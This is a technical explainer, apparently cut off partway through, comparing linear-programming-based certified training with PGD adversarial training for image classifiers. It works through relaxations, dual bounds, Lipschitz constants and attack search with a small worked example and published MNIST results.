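# Linear-programming-based and PGD-based robust training: mechanisms, perturbation radius, Lipschitz constants and accuracy compared

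## What do the two methods aim at, and what does a Lipschitz constant measure?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a class, such as the digit 3 or "truck". Neural networks do this very well on ordinary test images, but an attacker can make them return the wrong class by altering an image, usually by less than a person would notice. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Robust training methods train a network to resist such changes.

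LP training and PGD training both aim to limit the damage an attacker can do by changing a network's input. Computing the worst possible damage is a maximisation problem that nobody can solve exactly at a useful scale, so each method uses a substitute. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) minimise a guaranteed upper bound on the damage. LP training is named after the linear program that gives this bound, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) minimise the damage done by the worst input that a search procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD) finds. Networks trained with either method have also turned out to have smaller Lipschitz constants, which measure how sensitive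 a network's output is to changes in its input, although neither method sets out to control them.

### Scores, margins and norms

For a problem with k classes, the network computes k scores and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin of a labelled image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly, and an attacker has to reduce it to zero before the prediction can change.

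Two norms are in use for measuring the size of a change δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the δᵢ². The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

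Both training methods take a perturbation radius ε and allow every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. This constraint is only a convenient stand-in for "looks the same to a person", as both groups acknowledge. Wong and Kolter mention manufactured glasses that defeat face recognition and simple rotations that fool image classifiers, neither of which fits inside a small ℓ∞ ball.

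A network small enough to work through by hand will help. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers by zero: ReLU(z) = max{0, z}. The correct class has the fixed score 0.7, and the only rival class has the score ReLU(x₁+x₂) + ReLU(x₁−x₂). The margin is therefore

$$m(x) = 0.7 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At x = (0,0) both ReLUs are zero and the margin is 0.7. An attacker may move each input by at most ε. If both ReLUs are active, their sum is (x₁+x₂) + (x₁−x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is active, the sum is x₁+x₂ or x₁−x₂, which is also at most 2ε. If neither is active, the sum is zero. So the rival's score never exceeds 2ε, and it reaches 2ε at (ε, 0), which makes the exact worst-case margin 0.7 − 2ε. This margin is 0.3 at ε = 0.2 and stays positive for any ε below 0.35, so no attacker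 can flip the prediction with a radius below 0.35.

### The shared objective

Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on an example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for two classes equals log(1 + e^(−m)) and so falls as the margin m grows. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over N training images. Robust training replaces each image's loss by its worst-case loss, the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

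$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here f_θ(x) is the vector of scores and yᵢ is the correct class of image xᵢ. Mądry and colleagues write the same objective with an expectation over the data distribution instead of an average. They interpret the inner maximum as the attacker's problem and the outer minimum as the trainer's. In the small example, the loss at the origin is 0.403, and the worst-case loss at ε = 0.2 is 0.554, which corresponds to a margin of 0.3.

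This objective is attractive because if the worst-case loss at an image is close to zero, then every permitted perturbation has a loss close to zero, and none of them causes an error. That includes permitted perturbations produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. The argument holds only if the worst-case loss is the true maximum over all permitted perturbations.

### Why neither method computes the maximum

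The ReLUs make the maximum hard to compute. If every activation were the identity function, the whole network would be linear, and according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), a linear program could determine which outputs are reachable. Each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, and the network is linear again once the state of every unit is fixed. In principle, one could therefore check each combination of states separately, as the hand calculation above did with its four cases, but a single hidden layer of 50 units already permits up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵.

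*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that going through all of a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible general method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The number of pieces can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, at most n units per hidden layer and d inputs. Even approximating the network's maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every network.

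These are worst-case results, and exact verifiers do exist. They split the problem into cases and discard whole groups of cases at once. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that hard instances still often exceed any reasonable computing budget. That is tolerable for checking a finished network on some test images, but not for training, which would need an exact answer for every image at every pass through the data.

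So both methods put something computable in place of the maximum. PGD training uses the loss at one particular perturbed input, the one its search has found. That input lies within ε, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over all such inputs. LP training enlarges the set of outputs that the attacker can reach until the set has a simple shape (a relaxation), and then bounds the loss over the enlarged set. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Together:

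$$\text{loss at the PGD input} \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{LP bound}.$$

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) sets out both inequalities and the conditions that the right-hand one needs. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds each rival's. For these bounds to give an upper bound on the loss, the loss must rise when a rival's score rises and stay the same when the same constant is added to every score. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training, which includes PGD training, as optimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training, which includes LP training, as optimising an upper bound.

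PGD bounds the worst-case loss from below and LP bounds it from above, so their results support different conclusions. The worst-case loss can be high even when the loss at the PGD input is low, because the search may have missed a worse input. Mądry and colleagues grant that their experiments do not rule out isolated inputs that are much worse than the ones PGD found. A low LP bound proves that the worst-case loss is low for that image. A high LP bound may mean that the network is fragile or only that the relaxation is loose. Wong and Kolter report that their bounds are by far the tightest on networks trained to minimise them, so part of the effect of LP training is probably to make networks easier to verify.

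### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

The same three-way split appears when one tests a finished network. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within ε. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that no perturbation within ε causes an error. The true robust accuracy, which is the number one would like to have, lies between the last two:

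$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

An MNIST network that Wong and Kolter trained with their method at ε = 0.1 had a clean accuracy of 98.20%, an accuracy of 95.89% under PGD attack and a certified accuracy of 94.18%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 94.18% and 95.89%. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had a slightly higher clean accuracy, 98.93%, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 18.32% and the LP bound certified none of the test images, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 18.32%.

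Attacked and certified accuracy depend on the attack or verifier used as well as on the network. For the same network, a stronger attack lowers attacked accuracy and a better verifier raises certified accuracy. Comparisons between papers have to account for this. For example, Wong and Kolter certify with the LP bound itself, whereas Kaulen and colleagues define certified accuracy by exact verification.

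### Lipschitz constants and safe radii

The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity with no reference to labels or losses. For a function f it is the smallest L such that

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Because this must hold for every pair of inputs, including ones that look nothing like an image, it is also called the global Lipschitz constant. The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity with x and y restricted to a neighbourhood of one input. Both constants depend on the norms chosen.

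A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. In the small example, the margin has slope (−2, 0) where both ReLUs are active, which has ℓ2 length 2. The length is √2 where only one is active and 0 where neither is, so the margin's global constant is 2. The constant is also 2 when the ℓ∞ norm measures the input, because the steepness is then the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 2 whether one or both ReLUs are active. Around the point (−1, 0), both ReLUs stay inactive as long as each input moves by less than 0.5, so the local constant over that neighbourhood is 0.

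A slope limit and a margin together give a safe radius. If the margin function has Lipschitz constant K, then a perturbation δ lowers the margin by at most K‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change while

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{K}.$$

At the origin of the example, this gives 0.7 / 2 = 0.35, exactly the radius found by hand. At (−1, 0) the margin is also 0.7, so the formula again gives 0.35, but the true ℓ∞ radius there is 0.85. The guarantee is still valid but pessimistic, because the global constant does not reflect the flat region that the attacker must cross first.

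Published versions usually start from the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that an ℓ2 perturbation of size up to m(x) / (√2 L) is safe, where L is the ℓ2 constant of the scores. The √2 is there because the correct score can fall while a rival's rises. If the two changes together have Euclidean length at most L‖δ‖, their difference is at most √2 L‖δ‖. In the example only the rival's score moves, so the √2 is unnecessary and reduces the certified radius from 0.35 to about 0.25. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the rule for any ℓp norm, with 2^(1−1/p) in place of √2.

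Training uses ℓ∞ balls, while most measured Lipschitz constants are in ℓ2. A safe ℓ2 radius r guarantees safety only for ℓ∞ changes up to r/√d, or r/28 on MNIST. Froese and colleagues show that computing the exact constant for a ReLU network is NP-hard in every ℓp norm, but an upper bound on L is enough, because overestimating L only makes the certified radius smaller.

### Where the comparison comes from

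Fazlyab and colleagues developed such an upper bound, LipSDP, and compute it with a semidefinite program (similar to a linear program, but with matrices among its unknowns). To test it, they trained MNIST classifiers with the two robust methods, which they named LP-Train and PGD-Train, and compared these classifiers with ordinarily trained ones. The robustly trained networks had lower Lipschitz bounds.

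"Lipschitz-constrained" is a loose label for networks trained with LP or PGD. Luo and colleagues survey many methods that do constrain the Lipschitz constant L. Some clip the weights to a fixed range, some divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, and some keep the matrices orthogonal so that no layer can stretch its input. LP training and PGD training do none of this. Their common objective contains no term for L and no upper bound on it, and it depends on the network's behaviour only within ε of the training images.

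Making a network steeper can lower its worst-case loss. Multiplying both scores in the small example by ten raises the margin at the origin to 7 and the margin's Lipschitz constant from 2 to 20, but the worst-case loss at ε = 0.2 drops from 0.554 to 0.049. The lower constants that Fazlyab and colleagues measured are therefore a by-product of training, and the shared objective does not by itself guarantee them.

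## How does linear-programming-based training bound the worst case?

LP training minimises an upper bound that a computer can evaluate and differentiate in a few passes through the network. Wong and Kolter first work out how far an attacker can push the input of each ReLU. They then replace every ReLU with a few linear inequalities, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, and bound its optimal value without solving it. For the two-input example at the origin with ε = 0.2, the method gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin, compared with an exact worst-case margin of 0.3.

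### Limits on the input of each ReLU

A ReLU takes an input ẑ and outputs z = max{0, ẑ}. For each ReLU, the method needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on ẑ that hold under every permitted perturbation.

In the first hidden layer these limits are easy to find. There ẑ is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant b, and the attacker raises it the most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If w is the vector of weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), then

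$$l = w^\top x + b - \epsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad u = w^\top x + b + \epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

Both hidden units in the example have weights of size 1 on x₁ and x₂, so ‖w‖₁ = 2. At the origin with ε = 0.2, this gives l = −0.4 and u = 0.4 for each unit.

A unit with l ≥ 0 stays active under every permitted perturbation and copies its input, while a unit with u ≤ 0 stays inactive and outputs zero. Both behave linearly over the whole range of perturbations, so the method can treat them exactly. Units with l < 0 < u are harder to handle because an attacker may be able to switch them on or off. These units are called unstable, and both units in the example are of this kind.

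### The triangle relaxation

If one plots z against ẑ for an unstable unit, the possible pairs lie on a bent line, flat from l to 0 and then rising with slope 1 up to u. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line by the smallest convex set that contains it. This is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and three inequalities describe it:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(\hat z - l).$$

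The upper edge has slope u/(u−l), which is 0.5 in the example, so the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0.5ẑ + 0.2. For a stable unit, the relaxation is exact without a triangle.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reaches the same triangle in a different way. It describes a ReLU exactly by adding a switch a that must be 0 or 1, with z ≤ u·a and z ≤ ẑ − l(1−a) alongside the two lower inequalities. Setting a = 0 forces the output to zero, and a = 1 forces it to equal the input. An exact verifier has to search over the settings of all these switches. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, no search is needed, and the constraints give the triangle. Units in the relaxed network can therefore be partly on. In the example, a unit with input 0.2 and its switch at 0.75 may output as much as 0.3, while a real ReLU would output 0.2.

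### The linear program

For a given image and rival class, the relaxed problem is to find the smallest possible margin, which is the correct class's score minus the rival's. The variables are the pixels and the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs. Each pixel must stay within ε of its original value, each layer's weights tie its inputs to the previous layer's outputs, and each unstable unit must stay inside its triangle. The constraints and the margin are all linear, so this is a linear program.

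If the linear program's minimum is positive for every rival class, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction, because the relaxed set contains every output the attacker can reach.

In the example the margin is 0.7 − z₁ − z₂, so the attacker wants both hidden outputs to be high. Adding the two upper inequalities gives

$$z_1 + z_2 \;\le\; 0.5\,(\hat z_1 + \hat z_2) + 0.4 \;=\; x_1 + 0.4 \;\le\; 0.6,$$

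because ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ = 2x₁. The relaxed margin is therefore at least 0.1, and the point x = (0.2, 0) with both outputs at 0.3 attains it.

The linear-programming bound is 0.2 below the exact worst-case margin of 0.3 because the two triangles allow larger outputs than the ReLUs produce. At x = (0.2, 0), both ReLUs output 0.2, for a total of 0.4, but each triangle allows an extra 0.1, for a total of 0.6.

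### Why a rough solution is still a guarantee

Each linear program has about as many unknowns as the network has activations. MNIST has 60,000 training images and nine rival classes for each, so 100 passes through the data would require solving 54 million of these programs, plus more to compute the limits l and u. Wong and Kolter use weak duality to avoid solving any of them.

The hand calculation above used weak duality. It multiplied some constraints of the linear program by nonnegative weights (here, 1 for both upper inequalities) and added them to get a bound that holds at every permitted point. The dual of a linear program is the problem of choosing these weights to make the bound as tight as possible. Any weights that satisfy the dual's constraints form a feasible dual solution and give a lower bound on the margin. This bound is valid even if the weights are not optimal, because it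 follows from adding true inequalities.

A bad choice gives a weak bound. In the example, neither input exceeds 0.4, so neither output does, and the margin is therefore at least 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because it ignores the fact that x₂ cannot raise both inputs at once.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best dual solution attains exactly the optimal value of the relaxed problem, under mild conditions that the ReLU triangle meets. Moving to the dual therefore loosens the bound only when the dual solution used is not the best one.

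### The dual as a backward pass

Wong and Kolter's central result is that one can generate a feasible dual solution by running a slightly modified network backwards. Suppose the network has layers 1 to k, with ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ for weights Wᵢ and constants bᵢ. Let c be the vector with +1 at the correct class, −1 at the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that c multiplied by the scores is the margin over that rival. The backward pass is

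$$\nu_k = -c, \qquad \hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}, \qquad \nu_i = D_i\,\hat\nu_i.$$

The diagonal matrix Dᵢ holds one multiplier for each unit: 1 if the unit is always active, 0 if it is always inactive, and u/(u−l) if it is unstable. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes gradients in normal training, also uses a multiplier for each unit, but only 0 or 1.

These backward values then go into the dual objective, which is the guaranteed lower bound on the margin:

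$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \epsilon\,\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\,\sum_{j\ \text{unstable}} l_{ij}\,[\nu_{ij}]_+ .$$

Here [ν]₊ means max{0, ν}, and the inner sum runs over the unstable units of layer i.

In the example, the pass starts with −1 at the correct class and +1 at the rival. The output weights carry a value of 1 back to each hidden unit, where the multiplier 0.5 reduces it to 0.5. At the inputs, x₁ receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and x₂ receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so ν̂₁ = (1, 0).

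| Term of J | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| −Σ νᵀb | What the network's constants contribute to the margin | 0.7 |
| −xᵀν̂₁ | What the unperturbed image contributes | 0 |
| −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ | The most an attacker can take away by moving every pixel by ε, given the slopes of the modified network | −0.2 × 1 = −0.2 |
| Σ l[ν]₊ | The cost of the triangles' upper edges, which sit above zero when ẑ = 0 | 2 × (−0.4 × 0.5) = −0.4 |

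The sum is J = 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1, which matches the linear program's value. The third term also penalises steep slopes, which is why LP training is relevant to Lipschitz constants.

### The fixed slope

In the example, the backward values at both hidden units were positive, so the attacker wants their outputs to be high, and the triangle has only one upper edge. When the backward value at a unit is negative, the attacker wants its output to be low, and the triangle has two lower edges, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. Mixing them with weights 1−α and α gives z ≥ αẑ, which is valid for any α between 0 and 1. In the dual, α can be chosen separately for each unstable unit, and finding the best values would require an optimisation for each image.

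Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u−l) everywhere. Salman and colleagues show that this makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The triangle becomes a parallelogram that includes negative outputs, which no ReLU produces.

A variant of the example shows how a fixed slope can loosen the bound. The correct class now scores 0.7 + ReLU(x₁+x₂), and the rival always scores zero. A ReLU is never negative, so the worst-case margin is 0.7. With the fixed slope α = 0.5, the lower line falls to −0.2 at ẑ = −0.4, so J is 0.5. With α = 0, J would be exactly 0.7.

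In exchange, the whole backward pass becomes linear. The multipliers do not depend on the signs of the backward values, so the same matrices work for every rival class. Verifiers have since moved away from fixed slopes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes current verifiers that optimise the slopes by gradient methods, reach bounds competitive with those of linear programming, and still run efficiently on GPUs.

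### Limits in the deeper layers

The formula above for l and u is exact only for the first hidden layer, where the pixels vary independently. A unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, which all depend on the same pixels.

Wong and Kolter reuse J here. The backward pass can bound any linear function of a layer's outputs, so they treat each unit's input as if it were the margin. One pass gives the lower limit, and a second pass with the opposite sign gives the upper limit. The limits for the first hidden layer determine its triangles, which are then used to compute limits for the second layer, and so on up to the scores. Salman and colleagues point out that a loose limit in an early layer makes the later triangles larger and their limits looser, so errors build up with depth.

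Applying the first-layer formula at every layer would avoid all this work. This method, called interval bounds, treats each unit as if it could take any value within its limits regardless of the others. Wong and Kolter tried it on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units. One of the scores actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. Their relaxation gave nearly the same range, but interval bounds gave −11.68 to 13.47. They dismissed interval bounds as of little use, but by 2026 these had become the preferred method for certified training, according to De Palma.

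### The robust loss

Training needs a loss rather than a margin. For each rival class r, let Jᵣ be the lower bound on the margin over that class. With cross-entropy, the quantity that LP training minimises for one image is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{r \ne y} e^{-J_r}\Big).$$

This loss is the ordinary cross-entropy with every margin replaced by its guaranteed lower bound, so it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example, it equals log(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.644, while the true worst-case loss is 0.554.

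The bound becomes slightly looser with more than two classes, because each Jᵣ assumes the perturbation that is worst for its own rival class, while a real attacker has to choose one perturbation for all of them.

A computer can differentiate the limits l and u, the slopes and J with respect to the network's weights, so training works as usual. Each step computes the loss on a small batch of images and uses its gradient to update the weights. For MNIST, Wong and Kolter used Adam, a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 50 images. At ε = 0.1, training failed to converge from some random starting weights, which they fixed by starting at ε = 0.05 and raising it steadily over the first half of training.

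The optimiser can lower this loss by making the network more robust, but also by shrinking or removing the triangles. There is good evidence that the triangles largely disappear. Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable units in two MNIST networks of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. After LP training, about 121 units per image could still be unstable, compared with 546 after PGD training. About 65% of the LP-trained network's units stayed inactive under every permitted perturbation, compared with 18% in the PGD-trained network.

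### How loose the bound is in practice

The bound is only modestly loose on Wong and Kolter's own MNIST network. Tjeng and colleagues later checked every test image at ε = 0.1 with their exact verifier and found a true robust accuracy of 95.62%, compared with the certified 94.18%. Part of this gap may not come from the triangle relaxation, because the exact verifier only considers images with valid pixel values, while the linear program also includes values outside the valid range.

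Salman and colleagues measured how much certified accuracy is lost to the triangles and how much to Wong and Kolter's shortcut. They solved the linear programs exactly, both for the limits of every hidden unit and for the final margins, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. One test network was an LP-trained MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.1 its true robust accuracy was 85.55%. The exact linear programs certified 82.76% of the images and the shortcut certified 81.68%, so the triangles lowered certified accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and the shortcut lowered it by another 1.1.

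At ε = 0.3, the shortcut instead caused the larger loss, 6.7 points compared with 0.3 from the triangles. However, that network misclassified 39% of clean images, so the tightness of its bound is of limited interest.

The bound is much looser for networks that were not trained on it. For a PGD-trained network of the same design at ε = 0.1, the shortcut certified 28.66% of the images and the exact linear programs certified 38.41%, while the exact verifier proved at least 65.63% robust within its time limit. Solving the linear programs exactly narrows the gap, but most of it remains. Salman and colleagues call this limit a convex relaxation barrier and show that it applies to every method that relaxes each layer's activations separately in this way.

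Tighter relaxations can overcome this barrier. A triangle depends only on its unit's total input, not on which pixels contributed to it. Tjeng and colleagues note that one can add further constraints when the input is a weighted sum of quantities with known limits. In the example, ReLU(x₁+x₂) ≤ x₂ + 0.2 and ReLU(x₁−x₂) ≤ 0.2 − x₂ hold for every permitted perturbation. The two ReLU outputs therefore sum to at most 0.4, which recovers the exact margin of 0.3. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation of single ReLU neurons and reports that it substantially improves verification.

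### What it cost in 2018, and how the cost came down

Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took about 5 hours to train for 100 passes through the data on a single Titan X graphics card. They estimated that this took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Most of the computation goes into finding the limits l and u. The norm ‖ν̂₁‖₁ for each unit depends on how every pixel affects that unit, so the program sends one vector through the network for every pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image. It sends another for every unstable unit to compute the last term of J. In the worst case, the total computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

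Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, replaced the exact norms during training by random estimates. They used the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with very heavy tails. If one multiplies independent standard Cauchy numbers by weights v₁, v₂, … and adds them up, the sum again follows a Cauchy distribution, stretched by exactly ‖v‖₁. The absolute value of such a sum has ‖v‖₁ as its median. So one can estimate the norm by drawing several random vectors and taking the median of the results:

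$$\|\nu_1\|_1 \approx \operatorname{median}\big(|\nu_1^\top R|\big),$$

where ν₁ plays the role of ν̂₁ above and R is a matrix with r columns of random Cauchy numbers. The program never has to work out the effect of each pixel separately. It sends r random vectors through the network instead, and this works only because the fixed slope made the dual network linear. The last term of J yields to the same trick, since [ν]₊ = (|ν| + ν)/2.

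With r fixed, the computation grows linearly with the size of the network. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate still worked at 4.2 million. Most of the experiments used 50 random vectors. On MNIST, 10 vectors gave comparable results, and each pass through the data took less than a minute.

A median of random draws can fall below the true norm, which makes the estimated J too high to guarantee anything. Wong and colleagues therefore use the estimate only for training and compute the exact bound when they test the finished network, which takes less memory because the computer doesn't have to store gradients. The noise seems to do little harm, since certified accuracy on their small MNIST network at ε = 0.1 was 95.01% with the estimates and 95.52% with exact training.

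In the same work, Wong and colleagues extended LP training to residual networks, in which skip connections add an earlier layer's output to a later one. They derived a separate dual for each type of operation, so a program can assemble the dual of a whole network from these parts. A skip connection stays in the dual network but runs in the opposite direction. Linear operations have exact duals, so all the looseness still comes from the activations. They found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values during training, weakened the bound. It moves the inputs of the ReLUs towards zero, where more units are unstable.

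Their largest network had 107,496 hidden units and took 1,685 seconds per training pass on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, or about 28 hours for all 60 passes. They conceded that this was still far from the scale of ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection. All of these times were measured on 2018 hardware and software. They also combined several networks into cascades to certify more images.

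### What a certificate covers

If J is positive for every rival class, a correctly labelled image is certified as robust. The certificate holds for any ReLU network, however it was trained, and against any attack within ε, including by someone who knows all the weights.

The bound applies to one image at a time, so a low robust loss on the training set guarantees nothing about a new image until someone computes J for it. For a new image without a label, Wong and Kolter compute the bound for the class the network predicts. A positive bound proves that the prediction is the same everywhere within ε of the image, although the prediction may be wrong.

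The certificates also serve to detect attacks. Suppose an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most ε and flips the network's prediction. The original image lies within ε of the altered one and has a different prediction, so the altered image cannot receive a certificate. Flagging every image without a certificate therefore catches every such attack, but it also flags some harmless images.

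An image without a certificate may still be safe. In the example, J is 0.7 − 3ε at radius ε, so the method certifies the origin only up to ε = 0.233, although the true limit is 0.35. On real networks, Wong and Kolter find each image's largest certifiable radius in five or six steps of Newton's method. For correctly classified MNIST images, that radius was around 0.007 after ordinary training and about 0.1 after LP training at ε = 0.1.

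Certificates do not cover changes outside the ℓ∞ ball, such as the rotations mentioned earlier.

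## How does PGD-based training search for the worst case?

For each training image, PGD training starts at a random nearby point, takes gradient steps that increase the loss, and trains the network on the input it reaches. LP training instead computes a bound on the loss. PGD training works for almost any network that has gradients.

### The algorithm

For each image x with correct class y, Mądry and colleagues do the following:

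1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel. This gives the starting point x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
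5. Update the network's weights with the gradient of the loss at the final perturbed input.

As a formula, steps 2 and 3 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big),$$

where Π_ε clips each pixel to within ε of its value in the original image. The name says "descent" although the search climbs, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps per image on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10.

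### Why the step uses only the sign

If g is the gradient of the loss at the current point, a small change δ alters the loss by roughly gᵀδ. As with the first-layer limits in LP training, this weighted sum is largest when every pixel moves by the maximum allowed amount, α, in the direction of its weight's sign. The best step is therefore α·sign(g), which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₁.

For a gradient of (3, 1), the sign step α(1, 1) raises the loss by about 4α. A step along the gradient, scaled so that no pixel moves by more than α, is α(1, ⅓) and raises the loss by about 3.3α.

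A single step of size ε would reach the exact maximum if the gradient were the same everywhere in the ball (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*). The gradient of a ReLU network changes whenever a unit switches on or off, so PGD takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### The search in the two-input example

In the two-input example, the margin is 0.7 − ReLU(x₁+x₂) − ReLU(x₁−x₂), and its exact minimum within ε = 0.2 of the origin is 0.3. Suppose PGD starts at (−0.05, 0.10) with a step size of 0.05. Only the first ReLU is active there, so increasing either input raises the loss.

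| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.05, 0.10) | 0.65 |
| 1 | (0.00, 0.15) | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.05, 0.20) | 0.45 |
| 3 | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.40 |
| 4 | (0.15, 0.20) | 0.35 |
| 5 | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.30 |

From step 3 onwards, each step would move x₂ outside the permitted range, so the projection returns it to 0.20. PGD reaches the exact worst-case margin within five steps.

The diagonals of the box divide it into four equal triangles, and the result depends on which one PGD starts in. From the top or bottom triangle, PGD ends at a corner on the right, (0.2, 0.2) or (0.2, −0.2). From the right triangle, it moves straight to the right edge. The margin is 0.3 at all these endpoints. In the left triangle, both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, so PGD never moves and gives a margin of 0.7.

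Restarting PGD from several random points and keeping the worst result makes this failure much less likely. The chance that every run gets stuck is ¼ for one start, 1/16 for two, and less than one in a million for ten. The random start also matters because both ReLUs are exactly at their kink at the origin, which is the unperturbed image. Most software sets the slope there to zero, so a search that began there would fail every time.

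Mądry and colleagues use restarts for testing but not for training. Each image is used many times during training, and each time the search begins at a new random point. In the example, about a quarter of these searches would find only a harmless input.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though damaging inputs exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes it as an incomplete defence. The paper distinguishes networks that learn gradient masking during training from defences whose design causes it, for example by adding randomness or operations that have no gradient.

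Testing with a single PGD run can miss the worst case. In the example, the worst-case margin at ε = 0.4 is −0.1, so an attacker can flip the prediction. A run that starts in the left triangle finds a margin of 0.7 instead, so a tester who relied on one run would count the image as robust a quarter of the time. The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real networks. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 93.2% of test images correctly under a 40-step attack with one start, but 90.4% with 20 starts.

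A zero gradient may mean that the network really is insensitive there, rather than that its gradient is masked. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of that MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that those three only compared single pixels with a threshold. A pixel more than ε below the threshold has no effect on such a filter, whatever the attacker does. Masking is a problem only when a worse input lies within ε but outside the flat region.

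One warning sign is that random guesses do better than the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack that takes a small step in a random direction before following the gradient. This leaves less of the perturbation radius ε for the gradient step, so the attack should be weaker than one that follows the gradient from the start. If it is stronger, the gradient at the original image was probably misleading.

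### What justifies the weight update

The weight update treats the perturbed input as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which input is worst. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which one can ignore this. For a single image, let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be its maximum over the permitted δ. If g is differentiable in θ, its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ, and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

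$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

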